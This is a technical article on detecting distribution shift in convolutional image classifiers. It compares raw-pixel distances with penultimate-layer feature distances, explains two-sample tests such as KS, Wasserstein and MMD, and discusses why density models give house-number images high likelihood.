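# Feature-space and raw-pixel distances for detecting distribution shift in convolutional image classifiers

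## The monitoring problem and the two places to measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labeled pictures, whose classes are known, and measure its accuracy on labeled pictures they held back. That measurement is reliable only while new pictures resemble the old ones. Once the classifier is in use, usually nobody labels the pictures it receives, so its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. One remedy is to measure the distance between incoming images and a reference set of held-out images from the original distribution. Engineers can calculate this distance from the raw pixel values or from a shorter list of numbers that the network produces just before its final layer.

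In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a German collection of traffic sign photographs, and it classified 99.6% of the validation images correctly. They then applied artificial fog and frost to half of a test set, and accuracy over the whole set was about 64%. If accuracy on the unaltered half stayed roughly the same, the network classified fewer than three in ten of the altered images correctly. They could calculate the 64% because they had labels for the test images. A car on a foggy road has no labels for the signs it sees, so it can't calculate its network's accuracy, even though the network still outputs a class and a probability for every sign.

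The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, which includes software for detecting when glare, fog or dust has degraded the view. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting of such crashes. The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) listed nine crashes under investigation. A driver-assistance system does far more than classify signs, but it also needs a warning that does not depend on labels.

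### Kinds of shift

The reference data have a joint distribution p(x, y) over images x and labels y, and the data the classifier sees in use have a joint distribution q(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between p and q. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift change one factor and leave the other fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) summarizes them.

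In covariate shift the images change, q(x) ≠ p(x), while the relation from image to label stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). Fog is the usual example, because it makes road signs look paler without changing their labels. This assumption is harder to defend in very dense fog, where a sign may appear only as a grey rectangle with no clear label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also gives the examples of blurred images from a faulty camera and a vision model trained on daytime images but deployed at night.

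In label shift, the class proportions change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but each class looks the same as before, q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, a car that leaves the city for the motorway passes fewer no-parking signs and more speed-limit signs. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, but that case is best treated separately because the classifier has no output for the new class and so gets every image of it wrong.

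The remaining kind, often called concept shift, changes the relation between images and labels, so that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while the distribution of images stays the same. Suppose a road authority extends a lorry ban to all vehicles but keeps the same sign. Photographs of the sign look the same as before, but their correct label has changed.

A monitor that has only images cannot detect concept shift in this pure form. If q(x) = p(x), every quantity computed from x also keeps its distribution, whether it is a pixel or a deep feature. Label shift is normally detectable, because the distribution of images is a mixture of the classes, p(x) = Σ p(y)p(x|y), so a change in p(y) normally changes p(x). But an operator cannot tell from an alarm on unlabelled images alone whether the weather or the mix of signs changed.

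### From pixels to the feature vector

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of 3,072 values. Pixel space is the space of all such lists.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. On a colour image, a 3 by 3 pixel filter has 27 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the 27 values under the filter by these weights, adds up the products and an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. Each filter produces a map of where a small pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The next layer's filters run over all the maps together, so they respond to combinations of patterns. Pooling shrinks the maps, for example by replacing each 2 by 2 block with its average.

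*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the layer sizes for a small traffic-sign network of this type. Sixteen filters turn the image into 16 maps, and pooling halves each map's height and width. Another 32 filters and a second pooling step produce 32 maps of 8 by 8, or 2,048 values in total. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, reduces these to 128 features, and a final one turns the features into 43 scores, one for each class of sign.

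ResNet-18 is a deeper network, with 18 layers of weights, from the family that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced. In this family, shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a version adapted to CIFAR-10, with a 3 by 3 first convolution and no pooling immediately after it. The sizes are as follows.

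| Stage | Shape | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| First convolution and first group of blocks | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| Second group | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Third group | 8 × 8 × 256 | 16,384 |
| Fourth group | 4 × 4 × 512 | 8,192 |
| Global average pooling: h(x) | 512 | 512 |
| Final linear layer | 10 | 10 |

The representation of the image grows to about 21 times the image's original size before it shrinks. Global average pooling then replaces each of the last 512 maps with its mean, which removes most of the information about where in the image a pattern was. The result is the feature vector h(x), also called the embedding of x, which is the output of the penultimate layer, just before the final linear layer.

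The final layer computes ten scores, or logits, z = W·h(x) + b, where W is a 10 by 512 table of weights and b holds ten offsets. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The predicted class is the one with the largest score. The final layer has 5,130 of the 11,173,962 parameters in Gogulapati's network, and the rest are used to compute h(x).

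An image affects the output only through its feature vector h(x), so two images with the same h(x) receive the same ten probabilities, however different their pixels are. This is the basic reason for measuring distances between feature vectors. The risk is that these distances miss any change that the earlier layers cancel out. The length of the feature vector also varies between networks. It is 512 here but only 64 in the smaller CIFAR-10 network in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025), so raw feature distances from different networks cannot be compared.

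### Four questions

People who monitor classifiers often confuse four questions. They can ask whether the distribution has changed and whether accuracy has fallen in a window, which is a batch of new images tested together. They can also ask whether a single image is unusual and whether it is misclassified.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used two-sample tests to assess whether two sets of images came from the same distribution, p(x) = q(x), or different ones, p(x) ≠ q(x). Their windows ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. They wrote that it was "not possible for us to decide" whether any single image came from inside or outside the reference distribution. A single image can't reveal a change in the class mix, for example. If stop signs go from 5% to 10% of the images, the distribution has shifted, but every image in the window may be ordinary.

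Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, scores how unusual each image is. An unusual image can appear in a stream that has not shifted, because any large reference set also contains rare images.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran both window tests and single-image scores on aerial photographs, using values from just before the classification layer. Their ResNet-18 scored 98.21% on images from its own collection and 84.37% on a second collection with matching classes. Window tests generally detected the change more often as the window grew from 16 images to 64. The single-image scores did only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random shifted image above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. At thresholds set for a 95% true-positive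 rate, the false-positive rate was at least 83%. Window tests pool weak evidence from many images, so they can't run until enough images have arrived.

Whether a prediction is wrong is another separate question, since classifiers also make errors when there is no shift. Gogulapati's classifier got 708 of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images wrong. The paper's title suggests a guard against shift, but the experiments include no shift, and Gogulapati warns that the results do not measure how well the method detects it.

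Detecting a drop in accuracy requires a separate test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the expected loss too far above its level on the original distribution. The null hypothesis is "no harmful shift", so a change in the images that doesn't reduce accuracy is consistent with it, even though the change violates p(x) = q(x).

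Such harmless changes are easy to find. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, using one half of the circle as the reference set and the other half as the new data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. They found a shift even between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right than those in the test set, a difference they classed as harmless based on their own check.

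*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, explains how a shift can be detectable without reducing accuracy. Accuracy depends only on how much probability falls on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The remaining probability can move among the inputs it gets right, and a shift detector will respond to that movement. On four datasets where accuracy had dropped by less than about 4.84 percentage points, the study found that every detector that took no account of harm still detected the shift, with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

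The effect of a visible change on performance also depends on the classifier and its task. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, trained seven sign classifiers on clear images and tested them under twelve simulated conditions. Darkening reduced performance by a few percent at most, because preprocessing normalised the images, while severe blur reduced it by at least 27% for every classifier. The convolutional network tolerated haze fairly well. However, *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reported that haze, snow and rain each reduced performance by at least 48% on the harder task of finding signs in a whole street scene.

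### What "separates errors better" could mean

The claim examined here is that distances on h(x) separate errors better than distances on pixels. Farhad and colleagues make a version of this claim for their traffic signs. Pixel distances gave only a small separation, while distances on network features gave a clearer one after they further reduced the number of features. "Better" can mean at least three things here, and each needs a different experiment.

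Calling one distance better may mean that its test has higher power, the probability of reporting a shift that is really there. To compare the power of the two distances, an experimenter fixes the window size and the rate of false alarms on unshifted data, applies a shift, and counts how often each test reports it. This requires no labels from the new data, so the result doesn't measure how many mistakes the classifier makes on that data.

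The better distance may instead be the one that raises fewer alarms over harmless changes. To test for this, the experimenter needs shifts that are known not to affect accuracy. This goal conflicts with statistical power. An alarm over the rotated objects in *Failing Loudly* is a success if the aim is to detect shift, but a nuisance if the aim is to protect accuracy.

Or it may mean that the distance tracks error more closely. Over many windows, the distance should rise with the share of wrong predictions, and for single images it should tend to be larger when the prediction is wrong. Testing this requires labels, at least while the monitor is being evaluated.

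A distance can be good at detecting shift, detecting harmful shift or estimating lost accuracy without being good at all three. In a hypothetical example, a garage fits a car with a slightly brighter camera, and the car's sign classifier stays at 99% accuracy. A week later, fog lowers its accuracy to 60%. A pixel distance that triggers an alarm both times detects both shifts. A feature distance that triggers one only in the fog misses the camera change, but most operators would still prefer it because the camera change did no harm. If that feature distance is as large in a light mist, where accuracy is 95%, as in the thick fog, however, it is a poor guide to how many signs the classifier is misreading.

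## How two sets of images are compared and tested

A program that monitors a classifier must compute a distance between two sets of images, then test whether it is larger than chance would produce. Both steps are easiest to follow for a single variable, such as the brightness of one pixel or one entry of the feature vector.

### Distances for one variable

Suppose there are n values from the reference set and m from the window. Let F(x) be the share of reference values at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the window. As x increases, both curves climb in steps from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

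KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all x.

Only one point on the curves counts, so KS is the same for a brief gap as for a gap of equal height along most of the range. The Cramér-von Mises statistic instead adds up the squared gaps at all n + m values, and so responds to a modest gap that persists:

CvM ∝ Σ (F(x) − G(x))².

The sign ∝ leaves out a factor that depends only on n and m. The Anderson-Darling statistic also weights each gap, using the cumulative curve H(x) of the two samples pooled:

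AD ∝ Σ (F(x) − G(x))² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))].

The sum omits the largest value, where H = 1. In unshifted data, the gap fluctuates most in the middle of the range and least at the ends. Dividing by H(1 − H) therefore gives more weight to the ends, which helps when, say, a few images become very dark. The gaps are usually squared, as in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026), which compares one sample with a known curve. But Dowd uses absolute gaps for both statistics in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020), so values from different programs may not be comparable.

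The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, show that the 1-Wasserstein distance (W) between two samples of a single variable equals the average absolute difference between their matching quantiles. If the samples are the same size, one can sort both, pair values of equal rank, and average the absolute differences. W therefore measures how far the values have moved, in the units of the variable. Doubling every value in both samples doubles W but leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic unchanged, because KS depends only on the order of the values.

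Take a feature with reference values 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and window values 3, 5, 8, 9, 10. The curves are as follows.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x), reference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G(x), window | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

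The largest gap is at x = 7, so KS = 0.6. The sorted pairs differ by 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3, so the Wasserstein distance is W = 15/5 = 3. Adding up the gaps in the table also gives 3, because each step is one unit wide. If the window's largest value were 30 instead of 10, KS would still be 0.6 but W would rise to 7.

Dowd compared the power of these statistics on simulated samples of 50 values each. When only the mean changed, the Wasserstein distance, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling detected the change about equally often, and KS detected it less often. The Wasserstein distance detected changes in spread alone more often than the other three.

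The Epps-Singleton test, from *An omnibus test for the two-sample problem using the empirical characteristic function* (1986), does not use cumulative curves. It uses the characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(itx)], whose two parts are the average of cos(tx) and the average of sin(tx). The whole function determines the distribution, but the test needs it only at t = 0.4 and t = 0.8. The software library SciPy first scales these values by half the distance between the quartiles of the data. Each sample then has four averages. If d lists the four differences between the samples, and S_F and S_G are the covariance matrices of the cosines and sines within each sample, the statistic is

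W₂ = dᵀ (S_F/n + S_G/m)⁻¹ d.

In large unshifted samples, W₂ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. The test responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in the mean. One extreme value cannot dominate the result, because sines and cosines never exceed 1. The test also works on discrete data, such as pixel values with 256 levels. Farhad and colleagues added it to the distances in their traffic-sign monitor.

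### From a distance to a p-value

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have a distance of exactly zero, so a test uses a p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if there has been no shift. The test raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a level α, often 0.05. The rate of false alarms on unshifted data is then α.

For KS on continuous data, one table of critical values serves every variable. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the Wasserstein distance has no such table, because its behaviour on unshifted data depends on the distribution of the data. A permutation test works for any distance. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the steps:

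1. Compute the distance T between the reference set and the window.
2. Pool all n + m images and shuffle them. Call the first n "reference" and the rest "window", and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times, for example 999.
4. Raise an alarm if T is large compared with the shuffled distances.

The last step is to calculate a p-value. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a paper on bacterial DNA, gives the formula p = (1 + number of shuffled distances at or above T) / (B + 1), where T is the distance between the original two sets and B is the number of shuffles. Adding one to the numerator and denominator includes the original arrangement in the count, so 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

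Without a shift, the labels "reference" and "window" are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them is equally likely. In the example above, there are 252 ways to split the ten numbers into two groups of five, and 90 of them have a KS gap of at least 0.6. The p-value is therefore 90/252, or 0.36, so the gap is no evidence of a shift, even though it looks large. With five values on each side, only samples whose ranges do not overlap give a p-value below 0.05.

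### Many variables at once

One approach is to test each pixel value or feature separately. But testing all 512 ResNet-18 features at the 5% level would produce about 26 false alarms on average in each unshifted window. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the level α by the number of variables K and raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. At the 5% level, this threshold is about 0.0001 for 512 features and 0.000016 for 3,072 pixel values. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in the two halves of MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the threshold was 0.000063 and the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

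Bonferroni limits false alarms however the variables depend on one another, because the chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. It also lowers power, especially for neighbouring pixels, which carry much the same information. Permutation tests need more computation under the correction, because with 512 features no p-value can reach the threshold with fewer than 10,239 shuffles.

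Testing variables one by one also misses changes in how they vary together. Suppose two features each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and they always have the same value in the reference set but opposite values in the new data. Each feature has the same distribution in both sets, so every one-variable distance is zero apart from sampling noise, even though the sets have no image in common.

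Some monitors average the one-variable distances over all pixels or features. Like the individual distances, the average misses changes that affect only the dependence between variables. It also dilutes a change that affects few variables. If one feature out of 512 has a KS gap of 0.6 and the rest have none, the average is about 0.001. A threshold from a one-variable table is wrong for the average, which fluctuates more when the variables are correlated. Shuffling whole images between the two sets, keeping each image's values together, gives a valid threshold, but the average still misses changes in dependence.

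A joint test compares whole vectors. The usual choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest difference between the two samples' averages of any function in a class of smooth functions. In practice a program computes it from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is

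k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / γ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. With reference vectors x₁ to xₙ and window vectors y₁ to yₘ, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

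The formula adds the average similarity within one sample to the average similarity within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It leaves out each vector's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would raise the estimate. As a result, the estimate can be slightly negative when there is no shift.

With γ = 2, the average similarity for the two features that switch from agreeing to disagreeing is 0.57 between random images from the same set and 0.37 between images from different sets. The squared MMD is therefore about 0.40, so the joint test has a strong signal, while separate tests of each feature have none. This result depends on using a kernel such as the Gaussian, for which the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A linear kernel measures only differences between means.

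The bandwidth γ matters because a very small value makes every pair look unrelated and a very large one makes every pair look identical. The median rule sets γ to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled sample, so that a typical pair has a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37. (In the two-feature example, that median is 2.) The formula printed in *Failing Loudly* instead divides the squared distance by the median rather than its square, so two papers that cite the median rule may use quite different kernels. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) found the rule's origin unclear, but described it as a common first choice where no principled method exists. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, the median rule gave the highest power for shifted Gaussian data, while larger bandwidths did better for shifted Laplace data, which have heavier tails. Power fell for both kinds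 of data as the number of dimensions increased.

MMD also takes more computation than separate KS tests because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. With a thousand images in each set, the table of similarities has four million entries. A permutation test can compute this table once, but it must reassign the labels and sum the entries again for each shuffle. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) introduces a version that is hundreds of times faster and loses about a factor of √2 in power.

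Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction performed about as well as MMD in their experiments. In principle, MMD, as a joint test, should do better whenever the dependence between variables changes. But the shifts they simulated, such as noise, rotation and missing classes, probably changed many single variables too.

### Setting up a monitor

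A test is only valid if the two samples differ in nothing except the possible shift. That constrains which images can serve which purpose.

The network and any dimensionality reduction, such as PCA, must be fitted on the training images and then kept fixed. The reference set must consist of held-out images. A network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones, and may have memorised some of them, so their feature vectors tend to lie further from the boundaries between classes. If training images served as the reference, a feature distance could signal a shift where there is none. Pixel distances do not have this problem because pixel values do not depend on training. Rabanser and colleagues used held-out images as the reference, fitting their reductions on training images and testing validation images against test images. SafeML, the method that Farhad and colleagues extended,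 compares new data with the training data, which is safer for pixels than for features.

The window size affects the test's power and the delay before an alarm. To choose it, Farhad and colleagues drew larger and larger batches of correctly and incorrectly classified data until the test accepted all the correct batches and rejected all the incorrect ones. On simulated driving data, this resampling method gave a window of 140 samples, compared with 120 from a calculation based on a t-test. The resampling method needs labels, and it chooses a window that separates errors from correct predictions, which may not be the best size for detecting shift.

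The threshold should be set using only unshifted data. An engineer can set aside some images that are not in the reference set, draw many windows of the chosen size from them, and compute each window's distance to the reference set. Using the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is far too high for a camera. At 30 frames a second and 100 frames per window, it would mean 54 false alarms an hour. To allow only one a day, the threshold has to be high enough that only about one in 26,000 unshifted windows exceeds it, and estimating it directly takes many times that number of windows.

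Permutation tests can also give false alarms on video, because they treat consecutive frames as independent. A hundred frames may show only four signs, with 25 nearly identical pictures of each, and so carry little more information than four separate photographs. Shuffling scatters the near-copies over both groups, which makes the shuffled distances small, so the test can falsely report a shift during an ordinary minute of driving. An engineer can keep one frame per sign, or set the threshold on consecutive frames from many separate unshifted drives, so that the calibration windows contain the same repetition. Rabanser and colleagues listed shift detection on correlated data as an open problem.

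### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

Even a valid test only checks whether the two distributions are exactly equal. In practice they never are, and with enough images the test will detect even a trivial difference. For KS with n values on each side, the critical value at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 values, 0.019 for 10,000 and 0.0019 for a million. A gap of 0.02 is therefore far from significant with 100 values but significant with 10,000 or a million. The MNIST sixes produced a tiny p-value, for example, though Rabanser and colleagues judged that difference harmless.

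The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that there is no shift. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test may fail to reject equality because it lacks power. A p-value is therefore a poor measure of distance. Operators who want to follow the size of a shift should track the distance itself and compare it only between windows of equal size, because KS and Wasserstein distances tend to be larger in small samples even without a shift.

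One answer is to test whether the distance exceeds a tolerance ε, instead of whether it exceeds zero. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, built such a closeness test from a rescaled MMD. For the Gaussian kernel their distance is

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − s_P − s_Q),

where s_P and s_Q are the average similarities between two random images within each distribution. It lies between 0 and 1. The rescaling gives a larger value to tightly clustered distributions, because in their experiments these were easier to tell apart at the same MMD.

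To choose ε, an engineer can measure the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable, such as the original dataset and a second one on which the classifier still works well. Failing that, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding noise to the images and taking the largest amount that still seems negligible. With m images in each sample, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if the estimated distance exceeds ε + 1.645σ/√m, where σ is an estimate of its variability. As m grows, this threshold falls towards ε rather than zero, so a trivial shift stays below it. Permutation can't supply the threshold because shuffling simulates two identical distributions, whereas this null hypothesis allows them to differ by up to ε.

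Zhou and colleagues tried the test on features from ResNet50, a 50-layer network, with samples of 150 images. They compared ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a later version, ImageNet-V2, and sorted the 1,000 classes into ten groups by how much the network's average confidence differed between the two. They took the tolerance from the group with the fourth-smallest confidence gap, 0.186. The alarm rate stayed near 5% for groups with smaller gaps and rose for those with larger ones. However, the gaps measure confidence rather than accuracy, and some agreement between them and the alarm rate was to be expected because the network computes confidence from the same features.

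Liu and Gandy instead take as their null hypothesis that the distance is at least a margin θ, so rejecting it is positive evidence that the two distributions are close. The choice matters most when a window is small, because there may be too little data to reject either null hypothesis. A closeness test then tends to raise no alarm even if the shift exceeds the tolerance, while an equivalence test tends not to declare the distributions close even if they are. The equivalence test is therefore the more cautious choice for a car that must establish that conditions are familiar before it drives itself.

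## What a distance between pixels registers

A monitor can compare pixels in three ways. It can take each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately and compare its distribution (its marginal) between the reference set and the window. It can compute the Euclidean distance between whole images, ‖x − y‖ = √Σ(xⱼ − yⱼ)². Or it can use a density model, which estimates the likelihood p(x) from training images, to look for new images with unusually low likelihood.

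Incoming images have no matching originals, so a monitor that uses Euclidean distance has to average over pairs. If value j has mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ² in the reference set, and νⱼ and τⱼ² in the window, the average squared distance between an image from each is

E‖x − y‖² = Σⱼ [(μⱼ − νⱼ)² + σⱼ² + τⱼ²].

This average depends only on the mean and variance of each pixel value, so it contains no information about how pixels vary together. The distance to the nearest reference image and MMD with a Gaussian kernel both contain some of that information.

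### Four constructed cases

The table lists four changes to a set of images, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1.

| Change | Marginals | Euclidean distance | Likelihood | Should the classifier's answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 0.1 | All move | Small rise | Can rise or fall | No |
| Stripes move by one pixel | Depends on the reference set | Largest possible, image to image | About the same | No |
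| Triangles replace discs | None move | Average unchanged | Probably similar | Yes |
| Values shuffled between images | None move | Average unchanged | Falls sharply | Yes |

If a change in camera exposure raises every pixel value by 0.1, each marginal moves by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and each image moves √3,072 × 0.1, or 5.5, from its original. This is a small distance, since the CIFAR-10 pixel variances in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) imply that two random images are about 19.5 apart. The effect on likelihood is harder to predict. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports a likelihood-ratio score for telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 0.995 when the house numbers had a fifth of their normal brightness and 0.312 when the same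 house numbers had 1.8 times their normal brightness.

Moving an image of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes sideways by one pixel turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The distance between the two images is √3,072, or 55.4, the largest possible for images of this size. If the reference images start with a black stripe as often as a white one, the same move applied to all of them leaves each pixel's marginal distribution unchanged, but if they always start with black, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 1 at every pixel. A convolutional density model should give the original and shifted images about the same likelihood, because each pixel is still as predictable from its neighbours.

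New objects can also have the same average colours as the old ones. Suppose the reference images show discs, half of them white on black and half black on white, and the new images show triangles in the same two versions. Every pixel is white in half the images of each set, so the marginals and the average squared distance do not change. The classifier's answer should change, because in much of Europe a round sign prohibits something and a triangular one warns. The distance to the nearest reference image does reflect the new shape, but if a triangle differs from a disc over 15% of the image, that distance is only 21.5, less than half of what the stripes produced.

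The last change shuffles the values at each pixel position among the reference images, separately for each position. This preserves every marginal exactly but turns the images into coloured noise that fits no class. Likelihood detects this change well. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) found that a density model trained on CIFAR-10 separated random noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly.

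### Solar panels photographed by two providers

Euclidean distance can also be a weak guide to a classifier's behaviour on real photographs. In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) used aerial images of the same roofs from Google and from IGN, the French mapping agency. They trained a 50-layer ResNet to recognise solar panels in the Google images. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 on other Google images but 0.46 on the IGN images, where the network missed 68% of the panels. The roofs had barely changed, so most of the drop came from differences in how the two providers captured and processed the images.

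Across 4,321 test images, the change in the network's predicted probability of a panel had a correlation of 0.25 with the Euclidean distance between the two versions of each image and −0.41 with their structural similarity. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. In a linear fit, Euclidean distance would therefore account for about 6% of the variation in the probability change, and structural similarity for about 17%.

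Kasmi and colleagues computed both measures on coarse versions of the images, which lack detail finer than about 8 pixels, so these figures do not quite describe raw pixels. Some of the damaging change was in the fine detail. When they trained the network on blurred images, its F1 score on IGN images rose from 0.44 to 0.74, although the network also reported panels in 51% of the images that had none. The correlation for full-resolution pixels could be higher or lower. A change in probability is also not the same as an error.

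### Density models and the house numbers

A density model can learn which pixels vary together, but it can still fail to detect shifted inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a classifier should refuse inputs to which such a model gives low density. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea in 2018, models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, surprisingly gave higher density to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

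Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network f that turns an image into a vector of the same length, and training makes those vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution p_z as closely as possible. The likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues reported it in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.464 bits. SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs that the model had never met, got 2.389. Over 3,072 values, that gap makes the density of a typical house number about 2 to the power 3,300 times higher. Images of one constant colour did better still, at 0.589.

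Two other kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and averaging five Glow models did not correct this. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Under a Gaussian density with variance v, data with the same mean but variance τ² have an average log-density of a constant minus τ²/(2v) per pixel, so less varied data score higher. For a simplified Glow, in which the stretch is the same for every image, they derived an approximation in which SVHN scores higher whatever the model's parameters. When they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose. Euclidean distance has the same weakness. Given the two datasets' variances and assuming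 equal means, the average squared distance from a CIFAR-10 image is 345 to an SVHN image and 378 to another CIFAR-10 image.

Serrà and colleagues put the emphasis on complexity. Across a dozen datasets, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image file. They then averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which made it simpler without giving it any content, and its likelihood rose steadily. Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's figure, both in bits per dimension:

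S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

With Glow, this raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the flows' layers to explain the failure. Each layer transforms some pixels using a prediction from the others, and an accurate prediction raises the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any image, so a layer trained on clothes can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) also traced the worst failures to convolutional and coupling-layer models, which favour such local prediction, and found milder failures in flows built from dense networks.

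Researchers also disagreed about whether high density was the right criterion. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the density is greatest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies far from it, in a thin shell. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so that a value can be too high as well as too low. This caught several of the difficult cases. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejected the explanation behind the test. It argued that the true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution should be zero, because nobody would expect to draw one even with infinitely many draws, and that the model's estimate is therefore wrong.

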